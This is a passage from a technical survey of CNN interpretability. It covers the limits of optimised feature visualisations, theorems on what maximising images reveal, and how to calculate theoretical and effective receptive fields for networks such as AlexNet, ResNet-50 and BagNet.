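A defender of optimised images could argue that the method was not designed for these tasks. Participants predict responses to photographs, and photographs resemble other photographs more than they resemble an optimised image. Borowski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that this gives real images an unfair advantage, and answer that people who want to explain a network mostly want to know how its units behave on natural images. They acknowledge that their task cannot show how useful a visualisation is for other purposes, such as comparing networks.

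The reply is partly convincing. An optimised image can suggest an explanation that no photograph in the dataset would suggest, or reveal that a channel responds to an unnatural pattern. The experiments covered neither use, and in both, the analyst would go on to check the suggestion by other means. The reply is less convincing on the claim that optimised images separate what causes a channel to respond from what merely appears alongside the cause. The covering task came closer to testing this, and optimised images did no better there than real ones. The reply also doesn't help an analyst who uses an optimised image to claim that a channel detects, say, fur in photographs, since the experiments tested exactly that kind of claim.

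### How the network processes optimised and natural images

The human experiments do not explain why optimised images are less informative. The network itself may process them differently. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) examined this using images optimised for the units in GoogLeNet's last layer. Each of these units stands for one class, so it is clear which photographs should activate it.

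If an optimised crocodile and a photograph of a crocodile take the same path through the network, they should activate roughly the same units in each layer. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the units from most to least active. They then rescaled the result for each layer:

similarity = (r(optimised, same class) − r(different classes)) / (r(same class) − r(different classes))

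Here, r(same class) is the correlation between two photographs of the same class, and r(different classes) is the correlation between photographs of two different classes. Suppose that in some layer two crocodile photographs correlate at 0.5, and a crocodile photograph and a pizza photograph correlate at 0.3. An optimised crocodile image that correlates at 0.3 with crocodile photographs then has a similarity of 0, and one that correlates at 0.4 has a similarity of 0.5.

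The measured similarity was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, a crocodile photograph was no more similar to an optimised crocodile than to a photograph of a flower or a dog. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even high similarity in late layers would not prove that the activations arose in the same way.

Optimised images and photographs do activate the early layers differently, but it is less certain what this difference means. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures all over the picture, and images from the 2017 recipe have unusual colours and repeated patterns. A pencil drawing of a crocodile might also differ greatly from photographs in those layers, even though it clearly shows a crocodile. The difference matters most to an analyst who runs an optimised class image through the network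 to find out which early channels help it recognise the class in photographs. It matters less for visualising a channel in an early layer, because the path from the pixels to that channel is short. VITAL, which matches activations in several layers to those of photographs, should come closer to the path photographs take through the network, but it does so by copying properties of the photographs.

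Geirhos and colleagues also found channels that did not activate on any image in the ImageNet training set. ResNet-50 had 156 of them, or 0.69% of its channels, and GoogLeNet had none. The optimised images for these channels looked just like those for other channels, so an optimised image can show a pattern for a channel that has no effect on how the network classifies any training image. Ranking dataset examples by activation reveals the problem, because every activation is zero.

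Even an active channel's role cannot be determined from its preferred pattern alone, because that role also depends on the channel's outgoing connections, which neuroscientists call its projective field. Geirhos and colleagues cite a 1988 network that estimated the shape of shaded surfaces. Some of its units looked like edge detectors based on their inputs, but their outputs showed that they helped distinguish convex from concave surfaces.

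Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone can alter a network so that its visualisations no longer reflect its behaviour on natural images. An analyst should therefore not rely on visualisations alone for a network from an untrusted source.

### What a maximising image proves about a function

The experiments concern particular networks and people, but Geirhos and colleagues also ask what anyone could conclude from a perfect visualisation. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image with d pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. An analyst receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activations. The analyst may then use any rule to predict f(x) for a new image x.

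An analyst who always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem states that no rule can guarantee a closer guess if the analyst knows only that f is a neural network, or even that it was trained to minimise its error on a set of examples. For every such f and every rule, there is another function of the same kind, with the same two images and activations, for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

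A function of a single pixel, x, illustrates the argument. Suppose the lowest activation is 0, at x = 0, and the highest is 1, at x = 1. One function rises to 0.99 by x = 0.01 and then slowly to 1. Another rises slowly to 0.01 at x = 0.99 and then steeply to 1. At x = 0.5, their activations are about 0.995 and 0.005. An analyst who knows only the two extremes cannot tell the functions apart, so any prediction at x = 0.5 is wrong by at least about 0.495 for one of them. Knowing that the function is increasing and piecewise linear would not help, because both functions are.

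A second theorem covers an easier task, similar to the one Borowski and colleagues set their participants. The analyst only has to say whether f(x) is closer to the highest or the lowest activation. The table shows when a visualisation guarantees a correct answer.

| What the analyst knows about f | Approximate value of f(x) | Closer to highest or lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
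| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It always increases, or it is convex | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The negative result for linear functions with several inputs depends on which images the analyst allows. ("Linear" here allows a constant term.) Take f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with positive weights that add up to 1. If each pixel can vary between 0 and 1, the best image is (1, 1) and the worst is (0, 0), whatever the weights are. These images don't determine the function, because the activation at (1, 0) is w₁, which could be 0.01 or 0.99. If the analyst instead fixes the length of the image and allows negative values, the best image is proportional to the weights, and the highest and lowest activations give their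 scale and the constant term. The function is then completely known, which is why optimisation can recover the weights of a first-layer filter exactly.

Several things limit what the theorems imply for trained networks:

- They concern the worst case over all possible images, nearly all of which look like noise. A rule could fail on some of these and still be right on almost every photograph.
- They establish that a misleading function exists within each class, and give no estimate of how often training produces one.
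- The analyst in the theorems has only two images and two activations. In practice, an analyst can measure activations on as many photographs as desired. More data does not fully escape the problem, because without assumptions about f, no finite set of measurements determines its value on a new image. For the same reason, the theorems do not favour real images over optimised ones.

The human experiments support this cautious reading. People who saw optimised images predicted extreme responses in GoogLeNet with an accuracy of 72 to 82%, so trained networks must be more regular than the theorems require. But this regularity was of limited help, since accuracy in ResNet-50 fell almost to chance when the test photographs produced slightly less extreme responses. Knowing a rate L would help in principle, but adversarial examples show that activations can change greatly when an image changes very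 little, so L is unlikely to be small.

Geirhos and colleagues tested their theory's prediction that simpler units should be easier to understand. They started from a strongly activating photograph, optimised it further, and measured how much the gradient changed direction. In GoogLeNet, units whose gradient turned less during the first two steps were somewhat easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle of turn and human accuracy). Over all 512 steps, the correlation shrank to −0.13 and was not significant. They call this very preliminary evidence, and it is too weak to help an analyst decide which visualisations to trust.

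### Methods tuned until the images looked right

An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems distinguishes two kinds of repeated adjustment in feature visualisation. The algorithm adjusts the pixels to raise an activation, and researchers adjust the algorithm, keeping changes that make the images easier to understand. Yosinski and colleagues chose their settings in much the same way. A further objection is that if researchers keep discarding settings that give unintelligible images, the remaining images will look intelligible whether or not the units respond to intelligible patterns.

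The essay compares this to a psychologist who tries different analyses of the same data until one gives a significant result. Such exploration is a legitimate way to find ideas, but it does not test them. Similarly, recognisable visualisations do not confirm that a network has learned features that people can understand. The images are still useful, according to the essay, if viewers remember that the images may show only the most intelligible part of what a unit does.

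The human experiments partly avoid this problem because they score predictions about the network instead of how the images look. They also suggest a way to check a single channel, which is to state a prediction before testing it on new images. For example, the diverse optimised images for channel 143 of GoogLeNet's mixed4a layer suggested that the channel responds to fur texture and does not need eyes in the image.

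1. Write down the description ("fur texture, with or without eyes") and the most plausible alternative ("the top of a dog's head, with eyes").
2. Decide on the test images, the number of trials and the result that would count against the description. Fix the settings of the visualisation too, and do not change them afterwards.
3. Collect photographs that had no part in forming the description. Include some for which the two descriptions disagree, such as a fur coat and a close-up of a hairless animal's face. Choose them by their content, before measuring any activations.
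4. Pair the photographs and ask someone who has only the written description to predict which of each pair activates the channel more.
5. Run the network and count the correct predictions.

If the aim is to describe the channel's ordinary behaviour, some pairs should also come from the middle of its activation range, chosen with a separate set of photographs.

The number of correct predictions should be compared with the number people get right without the description. Someone guessing at random on 40 pairs has about a 2% chance of getting 27 or more right. If people without the description would already be right 60% of the time, their chance of getting 27 or more is about one in five, and only a score of 30 or more has a probability below 5%. The analyst should therefore also give the same pairs to people who have not seen the description.

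## Computing the receptive field from the architecture

A unit's theoretical receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. An analyst can calculate this region before training the network, using the width, stride and padding of the filters between the image and the unit. Finding out which pattern a channel responds to, however, requires testing predictions on new photographs.

### The size of the region

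Height and width work in the same way, so one dimension is enough. Suppose r(l) neighbouring units in layer l contribute to the target unit, and each of them applies a filter of width k with stride s to the layer below. The first of these units reads k units in layer l − 1. Each of the remaining r(l) − 1 units lies s positions further along and extends the region by s. The number of contributing units in layer l − 1 is therefore

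r(l−1) = k + s(r(l) − 1) = s·r(l) + (k − s)

In the target's own layer, r is 1. Applying the formula once per layer, down to the image, gives the size of the field in pixels, r(0). *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* also solves the recurrence, which gives

r(0) = 1 + Σ (k(l) − 1) × s(1) × s(2) × … × s(l−1), summed over all layers l

The product of the earlier strides (1 for the first layer) is the distance in pixels between neighbouring units in layer l − 1, and a filter of width k spans k − 1 of these distances. A filter of width 3 therefore adds 2 pixels to the receptive field in the first layer, but 32 in a layer whose inputs are 16 pixels apart. Layers that treat each position separately, such as ReLU, have a width of 1 and add nothing. Padding does not affect the size of the receptive field.

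The closed form also works upwards from the image, adding one term per layer. Le and Borji (2017) compare the two directions in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*. One upward pass gives the field of every layer, while the downward recurrence must restart for each target layer. Le and Borji call the theoretical field the "effective receptive field", a name that most researchers use for the region measured with gradients, and they use "receptive field" for the filter's extent on the layer directly below.

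### AlexNet layer by layer

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the 2012 AlexNet paper, gives all the widths and strides needed for the calculation. In the table, "spacing" is the distance in pixels between neighbouring units of the layer.

| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Pixels added | Field | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
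| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 11 | 4 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 19 | 8 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 4 × 8 = 32 | 51 | 8 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 67 | 16 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 99 | 16 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 131 | 16 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 163 | 16 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 195 | 32 |

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) lists the same theoretical sizes for pool1, pool2, conv3, conv4 and pool5. AlexNet also has two normalisation layers, which rescale each activation using neighbouring channels at the same position. These layers have a width of 1, so they do not change these sizes.

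The downward recurrence provides a check. Starting from one pool5 unit, it gives 3 units in conv5, 5 in conv4, 7 in conv3, 9 in pool2, 19 in conv2, 23 in pool1, 47 in conv1 and 195 pixels in the input. Both calculations end at 195 pixels, but their intermediate values differ because the upward pass measures everything in pixels and the downward pass counts units.

### The position of the region

To show a crop around the position where a unit was most active, an analyst also needs to know where its field lies. Number the units of each layer from 0, and let p be the number of zeros that a layer adds on the left. The leftmost and rightmost contributing units, u and v, then follow from

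u(l−1) = s·u(l) − p

v(l−1) = s·v(l) − p + k − 1

Carried down to the image, these give a simple rule for the target unit at position u:

first pixel = S·u − P

last pixel = first pixel + r(0) − 1

The effective stride S is the product of all the strides. The effective padding P is the sum, over all layers, of each layer's padding p times the product of the earlier layers' strides. The field's centre lies (r(0) − 1)/2 pixels to the right of its first pixel.

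For pool5 in AlexNet, S is 32. The usual implementation adds two zeros on each side before conv2 and one before each of conv3, conv4 and conv5, so P is 2 × 8 + 3 × 16 = 64. Pool5 has six units in each direction. On an image 227 pixels wide, with pixels numbered from 0 to 226, their fields are:

| Unit | Calculated field | Pixels inside the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −64 to 130 | 131 |
| 1 | −32 to 162 | 163 |
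| 2 | 0 to 194 | 195 |
| 3 | 32 to 226 | 195 |
| 4 | 64 to 258 | 163 |
| 5 | 96 to 290 | 131 |

Only the middle four of the 36 units in the grid have their whole receptive field inside the image. The others depend partly on zeros that the network adds between layers.

Stretching the 6-by-6 grid of activations over the image is a common but inaccurate way to locate a unit. It puts the centre of unit 0 near pixel 19, while the unit's calculated receptive field is centred on pixel 33.

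Pooling layers handle borders differently from convolutions, and the rules vary between software libraries. According to *MatConvNet* (2014), the manual of a MATLAB library, MatConvNet crops a pooling window that crosses the border, so an average covers fewer values there. Caffe, another library of that period, places the last window so that it includes the last pixel, even if part of the window falls outside the border. For a row of eight values, with a pooling width of 3 and a stride of 2, MatConvNet makes three windows and ignores the eighth value, whereas Caffe adds a fourth window that covers the seventh and eighth values and one position beyond the border. PyTorch offers both rules through the `ceil_mode` setting of its pooling layers, so an analyst who converts an old model should check which rule it used.

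### Networks with several paths

In Inception networks and ResNet, each path from the image to a unit has its own field size, effective stride and effective padding, so the fields of different paths can drift apart. In an example from Araujo and colleagues, a network adds the results of two paths. Path A has one filter of width 5 with a stride of 2, two zeros on the left and one on the right. Path B has two filters of width 3 with a stride of 1 and no padding. On a row of eight pixels, both produce four values:

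| Output unit | Field through A | Field through B | Combined width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 to 8 | 3 to 7 | 6 |

The size of the field now depends on the unit's position, so no single number describes the layer. This can't happen if the network is aligned, which means that all paths to a unit have fields with the same centre. For any two paths i and j, alignment requires

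S(i) = S(j)

−P(i) + (r(i) − 1)/2 = −P(j) + (r(j) − 1)/2

and both conditions must hold at every layer. The example violates both, since the effective strides are 2 and 1 and the two sides of the second equation are 0 and 2. Filters of odd width k with (k − 1)/2 zeros on each side always satisfy the second condition. In an aligned network, the largest field contains all the others, so the path with the largest field determines the size and the effective padding.

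Following every path separately would be slow. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, each with a shortcut around it, which makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 paths. Araujo and colleagues describe a procedure that handles each connection only once:

1. Sort the layers so that each one depends only on layers earlier in the list.
2. Give the target layer r = 1, S = 1 and P = 0.
3. Go through the list backwards. At each layer, calculate the values for every layer that feeds it: s·r + k − s for the size, s·S for the effective stride and s·P + p for the effective padding.
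4. If a feeding layer already has values from another path, check that the two sets satisfy the alignment conditions, then keep the set with the larger r.
5. Read off the values at the image.

The order matters because the procedure must consider every path from a layer to the target before moving on to that layer's inputs.

For ResNet-50, the first convolution (width 7, stride 2) and the pooling layer after it (width 3, stride 2) give a receptive field of 11 pixels. Each block after that has one filter of width 3, and its other filters have width 1. The blocks come in groups of 3, 4, 6 and 3, and the inputs to their width-3 filters are 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart, respectively. The groups add 24, 64, 192 and 192 pixels, for a total of 483. The path that takes every shortcut has a field of only 11 pixels.

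Small differences in implementation affect the receptive field. The ResNet-50 in torchvision applies three of its strides in filters of width 3 instead of width 1, which reduces the field to 427 pixels. It is safest to calculate the field from the code of the network under study, even if a published table lists a network of the same name.

### Dilation, upsampling and layers that read the whole image

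A dilated convolution leaves gaps between the pixels that its filter reads. With a dilation factor α, a filter of width k spans α(k − 1) + 1 positions, and this number replaces k in the formulas. A filter of width 3 with a dilation of 4 spans nine positions but reads only three of them. The calculated receptive field can therefore contain pixels that have no influence on the output. The same happens when a stride is larger than the filter.

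Upsampling layers increase the resolution by interpolating between units, and k is the number of units that contribute to each new value. Suppose a layer's units have a receptive field of 67 pixels and are 16 pixels apart. If upsampling doubles the resolution by interpolating between pairs of neighbours, the field grows by one spacing to 83 pixels, and the new units are 8 pixels apart.

Other layers extend the field to the whole image in a single step. Global pooling averages each channel over all positions, and a fully connected layer works like a filter as wide as the grid below it. In AlexNet, the first fully connected layer spans all six pool5 units, so its field is 195 + 5 × 32 = 355 pixels wide, from −64 to 290. Attention layers let every position draw on every other, so in a vision transformer the field covers the whole image from the first layer.

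Squeeze-and-excitation modules are easier to overlook because they sit inside ordinary convolutional networks. Each module averages every channel over the whole image and rescales the channels using those averages, so every later unit depends on every pixel. Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, added these modules and two kinds of spatial attention to a ResNet-18. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to measure how much of the task the network had solved by that layer, and found that the additions hardly changed the results. A receptive field calculated without the modules may therefore still describe such a network usefully, although it is no longer a strict limit.

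During training, batch normalisation rescales each channel using averages over all positions and all images in the batch, so a unit's activation depends even on other images. After training, it uses fixed constants and does not enlarge the receptive field. An analyst should therefore switch the network to evaluation mode before measuring anything.

The receptive fields of some networks cannot be calculated from the architecture alone. For example, *MatConvNet* points out that an object detector that first selects which part of the image to crop has receptive fields that depend on the image.

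### Field size and accuracy in published networks

Araujo and colleagues calculated the receptive field of the last convolutional or pooling layer in a range of image classifiers. The classifiers all have an effective stride of 32.

| Network | Field in pixels | Effective padding |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 195 | 64 |
| VGG-16 | 212 | 90 |
| MobileNet | 315 | 126 |
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 239 |
| Inception-v2 | 699 | 318 |
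| ResNet-101 | 1,027 | 511 |
| Inception-v3 | 1,311 | 618 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,507 | 751 |
| ResNet-200 | 1,763 | 879 |
| Inception-v4 | 2,071 | 998 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 3,039 | 1,482 |

Accuracy on ImageNet rose roughly with the logarithm of receptive field size, so each doubling came with a similar gain. MobileNet, which has a larger receptive field than VGG-16, was almost as accurate with one twenty-seventh of the computation. Araujo and colleagues conjecture that a large receptive field is necessary for high-level recognition, but say it is not sufficient. The networks also differ in depth, width, shortcuts and normalisation, any of which could explain the gains. To test the conjecture, Araujo and colleagues suggest varying filter widths and strides within one architecture.

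Richter and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on small images, mainly the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10. They predicted that a layer would stop helping once the receptive field of its input was larger than the image, because the layer could then add no information from a new part of the image. In VGG-16, the seventh convolution has a field of 40 pixels, and pooling raises this to 44, so the eighth convolution is the first whose input has a field larger than 32 pixels. The simple classifiers improved from layer to layer until about this point, then levelled off. In networks with several paths, the smallest field predicted where the improvement stopped, and the largest had no apparent effect.

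Richter and colleagues also removed two early strides from a ResNet-34, which made every receptive field four times smaller. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.8% to 92.2%. The change also gave the network finer grids of activations and required more computation, so the smaller fields may not have caused the improvement. Still, a field much larger than the image has no value in itself, which is enough to prevent the trend in the table from continuing.

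### Limits of the calculation

In an aligned network, every unit in a layer has a receptive field of the same size, except where the border cuts it off. All 256 channels in AlexNet's conv5 have a calculated field size of 163 pixels, whether they respond to a small dot or a whole face. *Size Matters* (2021) describes this size as an upper bound on the patterns a layer can detect. Training determines how much of the field each channel uses, and pixels near the centre usually have more influence than those near the edge.

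The share of an image that a receptive field covers also depends on the image's resolution. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) calculates fields of 3, 5, 9 and 13 pixels for the first four layers of Impala, a network for reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Thirteen pixels cover about a fifth of the width of a 64-pixel image but only about a tenth of a 128-pixel one. Enlarging a photograph before running the network therefore reduces the part of the scene that each unit's field covers.

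Once the receptive field covers the whole image, calculating it rules out no pixels. In ResNet-50, even the corner unit of the last convolutional layer has a field that spans pixel positions −239 to 243, which includes every pixel of a 224-pixel image. The calculation is most informative in early layers. If a pool1 unit in AlexNet responds strongly to a photograph, a 19-by-19-pixel crop contains everything that could have caused the response.

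### A classifier that sees only small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a network whose receptive field stays small through its last convolutional layer. They started from ResNet-50, replaced most of the 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters and changed some strides. The three versions have receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. For each patch of that size, the network computes 2,048 features, and a linear classifier converts them into a score for every class. The image's score for each class is the average over all patches, so the arrangement of the patches doesn't affect it.

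With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about 0.6% of the area of a 224-pixel image, the network ranked the correct class in its top five in 80.5% of cases. This matches AlexNet, whose receptive field is more than ten times as wide. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the network's accuracy rose to 87.6%. A large receptive field is therefore not necessary for this level of accuracy on ImageNet, though the higher accuracy of later networks may require one.

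Because the image's score is an average of patch scores, a map of the patch scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed. Researchers can use these maps to test attribution methods, which normally have no correct answer to compare with. If two changes to an image are too far apart for any patch to contain both, their combined effect on the score is the sum of their separate effects.

Brendel and Bethge checked how closely ordinary networks match this behaviour. They blanked out squares of an image one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, although its field is 212 pixels wide. Scrambling the layout of images while keeping their local textures intact lowered its accuracy only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions,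 so the similarity to BagNet has limits. Still, both tests show that a theoretical field can be much wider than the distances over which a network combines information.

BagNet is slower than ResNet-50, the network it is based on, because it reduces the resolution less across its layers. It processed about 155 images per second, compared with ResNet-50's 570.

The highest-scoring patches also resolve some of the ambiguity that dataset examples usually leave. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, many of them showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the photograph. In an ordinary network, the fish elsewhere in the picture might have caused the response, but in BagNet nothing outside a patch can contribute to its score, so the fingers and background must be enough. Within the patch, BagNet is as nonlinear as any other network, so the limited receptive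 field doesn't help determine whether it responded to the fingers or the background.

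## Measuring influence with gradients

The calculated receptive field treats all its pixels alike, even those at the edge that may barely affect the unit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used gradients to measure the effective receptive field, the part with a non-negligible influence on the unit. Their procedure has four steps:

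1. Run an input through the network.
2. Set the backward signal to 1 at the central unit of the layer and to 0 at every other unit.
3. Pass the signal back to the pixels, which gives the central unit's gradient.
4. Repeat with other inputs and average the results.

In training, the backward pass starts from the network's error, but software can start it from any signal, so measuring influence doesn't require an error function. The central unit is a sensible default because padding affects it least.

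Gradients with opposite signs can cancel when averaged. If brightening a pixel raises the activation at a rate of 2 on one image and lowers it at the same rate on another, the plain average is 0, although the pixel affects the activation on both. Averaging absolute values gives 2, and averaging squares gives 4. Later studies use either of these or keep only the positive gradients. Cancellation can also occur across channels. A starting signal of 1 on every channel at the central position gives the gradient of the channels' sum, so a pixel that raises one channel and lowers another may seem to have no influence. To study one channel, the analyst can put the 1 on that channel alone.

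### Counting paths from the pixels to the unit

The simplest case is a stack of layers with one channel each, a stride of 1, no ReLU, and filters whose weights are all 1. The gradient at a pixel is then the number of paths from that pixel to the unit. With filters of width 3, the counts along a row of pixels are as follows:

| Layers | Paths from each pixel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
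| 3 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 |
| 5 | 1, 5, 15, 30, 45, 51, 45, 30, 15, 5, 1 |

A pixel at the edge of the receptive field has only one path, which moves outwards in every layer, whereas a central pixel has many. With five layers, the middle seven of the eleven pixels account for 231 of the 243 paths. With 20 layers, the central pixel has about 377 million paths, while each edge pixel still has one.

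A path chosen at random moves −1, 0 or +1 pixels in each layer, with equal probability. The share of paths that end at a given pixel is therefore the probability that these steps add up to its distance from the centre. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent steps is approximately Gaussian, so influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve. A step with k equally likely lengths has a variance of (k² − 1)/12. Variances of independent steps add up, so n layers give a standard deviation of

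√(n(k² − 1)/12)

For filters of width 3, each layer adds 2/3 to the variance. The table applies the formula to the four depths that Luo and colleagues tested.

| Layers | Theoretical width | Standard deviation | Width of two standard deviations each way | Share of theoretical width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 1.8 | 7 | 66% |
| 10 | 21 | 2.6 | 10 | 49% |
| 20 | 41 | 3.7 | 15 | 36% |
| 40 | 81 | 5.2 | 21 | 26% |

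The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the effective field grows only with the square root of that number, so doubling the effective field's width takes four times as many layers. Widening the filters enlarges the effective field more efficiently than adding layers. Five layers of width-9 filters and 20 layers of width-3 filters both have a theoretical field 41 pixels wide, but the formula gives an effective width of 23 pixels for the five-layer network and 15 for the 20-layer one.

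In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical steps are independent, so the path counts multiply. With five layers, a corner pixel has one path and the central pixel has 51 × 51 = 2,601.

### Where the derivation stops applying

Real filters have positive and negative weights. If the weights are random with an average of zero, the average gradient is zero everywhere, but its variance follows the same path counts as before, so the Gaussian describes the squared gradients. Absolute gradients give a bell curve about 1.4 times as wide, because the square root of a Gaussian falls off more slowly. For a random network of 20 layers, the curve would be about 15 pixels wide with squared gradients and 21 with absolute gradients, so widths are hard to compare between studies that use different measures.

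If the weights are all non-negative but unequal, they act as the probabilities of the steps, which can change the result completely. For example, if every filter has the weights 0, 0, 1, every step goes one pixel to the right, and after 20 layers the unit depends on a single pixel at the edge of its theoretical field. The derivation therefore describes typical stacked convolutions, and training could produce something else.

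To keep the Gaussian result with ReLU, Luo and colleagues also assume that activations are symmetric around zero and that whether a unit is active does not depend on the weights or on the gradients from the layers above. The symmetry assumption is reasonable for a network with random weights. After training, independence fails because the same weights determine both the activations and the gradients. Training also makes filters in different layers depend on each other, whereas the derivation treats the steps as independent. The central limit theorem describes the overall shape of the distribution, so an individual pixel's influence can deviate from the Gaussian curve even when every assumption holds.

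### Experiments on random networks

Luo and colleagues tested the derivation on networks with 3 × 3 filters, using random inputs and averaging over 20 runs. Networks without ReLU produced almost perfect Gaussians, whether the weights were all equal or random. Networks with ReLU produced slightly less regular shapes. These shapes were much smoother in a second set of measurements on 20-layer networks, averaged over 100 runs with new weights and inputs each time.

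The measurements agreed well, but not exactly, with the derivation. On logarithmic axes, the size of the effective field grew with depth at a slope of 0.56 (predicted 0.5), and its share of the theoretical field shrank at a slope of −0.43 (predicted −0.5). At the fitted slope, doubling the depth multiplies the size by 1.47 instead of the predicted 1.41.

Any size measured this way depends on the threshold for counting a pixel. Luo and colleagues count a pixel if its value is above 4.55% of the central pixel's value, and describe this as two standard deviations. But a Gaussian has 13.5% of its peak value at two standard deviations, and falls to 4.55% at about 2.5. For the 20-layer network in the table, a 13.5% threshold gives a width of 15 pixels and a 4.55% threshold gives 18.

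They also replaced three layers of a 15-layer network with either stride-2 or dilated convolutions, and both changes enlarged the effective field considerably. The path argument explains this, because a layer that reads inputs d pixels apart takes steps d times as long and so adds d² times the variance. Fifteen ordinary layers give a standard deviation of 3.2 pixels, which rises to 8 when three of them have dilation factors of 2, 4 and 8. The theoretical width grows proportionally less, from 31 to 53 pixels.

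The dilated network's field was rectangular instead of round, possibly because the layer with a dilation of 8 contributes two thirds of the variance, and a sum dominated by one term does not become Gaussian.

Shortcuts, as in ResNet, make the effective receptive field smaller, because a path that skips a layer does not move sideways there. If half of the paths skipped a layer with a 3-wide kernel, that layer would add 1/3 to the variance instead of 2/3.

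### The effective field after training

Luo and colleagues then trained two ResNets. The first, which had 17 residual blocks and no subsampling, classified the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 with a test accuracy of 89%. Its theoretical receptive field was 74 pixels wide. The effective field grew significantly during training but still did not fill the image.

The second network labelled each part of the street scenes in the CamVid dataset. It had 16 residual blocks and halved the resolution four times, which gave it a theoretical receptive field 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards. Even after training, the effective field, treated as a circle, covered only about 7% of the theoretical area.

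The growth shows that the architecture and random initial weights do not fully determine the size of the effective receptive field. Luo and colleagues suspect that standard initialisation starts networks with fields that are too small. They tried giving the outer weights of each filter a larger initial scale than the central ones. In a few cases this made training on CIFAR-10 30% faster, but the benefit was not always significant.

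A more recent study suggests that the data determine how far the field grows. In *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution*, Lan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained ResNets to predict how the crystal grains in a metal change over time. One network had a theoretical field 35 pixels across, but its effective field averaged only 12.3 pixels across, or 9.7% of the theoretical field's area, even with a low threshold of 1% of the largest gradient. The effective field's shape depended on the image. It was nearly the same everywhere inside a grain, but it stretched along the boundary between two grains and broadened where several grains met.

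Lan and colleagues also varied the depth of the network and how far ahead it had to predict. The effective field grew with the theoretical one at first and then levelled off. It levelled off at a larger size in networks that predicted further ahead, as expected, since changes from further away have time to arrive. Prediction errors fell steeply until the effective field levelled off and more slowly after that. An analyst who finds a small effective field can likewise test a deeper network. If its effective field is larger, the architecture was probably the constraint. If not, the task may not require a larger field.

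In *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks*, Lee, Lee and Kang (2026) measured the field at the end of each of ResNet-50's four stages, averaged over 5,000 photographs. It grew by an average factor of 2.29 per stage, which they compare with the stride of 2 between stages, but the number of layers in each stage also matters. Without shortcuts, the path formula gives factors of 2.3, 2.4 and 1.6, an average of 2.1. The formula therefore predicts the relative growth in this trained network fairly well, though this comparison doesn't test its prediction of absolute size.

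### Networks that can reach the whole input

A network whose theoretical receptive field covers the whole input may use only part of it. Mohseni, Duffield and Wong (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series*, measured how much neural processes use. These networks predict a function from scattered observations, which in this case lay between −3 and 3 on a line. For each prediction, they calculated the share of the total squared gradient that came from observations within a distance of 1. If influence were spread evenly across the input range, this share would be 33%.

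The SConvCNP model mixes information from the whole line through a Fourier transform, but it made little use of distant observations. Nearly 100% of its squared gradient came from nearby observations before training, and most of it still did afterwards.

Two other models with global reach, SFConvCNP and SFVConvCNP, started at 25 to 29%. Training raised these shares to 70% and 96% on functions with short-range correlations, but only to 59% and 44% on periodic functions, where distant observations are informative. These results fit the idea that training adapts the receptive field to the task, although one-dimensional models may not behave like image networks.

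The study also found that the measure can be misleading. Another model appeared to be 99% local on the short-range functions, but its gradients were so close to zero that the figure reflected only noise. Maps usually show gradients relative to the largest one, which hides how small they are, so an analyst should also record the unscaled values.

Vision transformers also have global reach, but their measured influence can be uneven. *VisionHOPE* (2026) averaged gradients over 50,000 ImageNet images and found that influence in the transformer DeiT-S was concentrated around the centre. It measured influence only up to the output of the second block, so the result does not describe the whole network.

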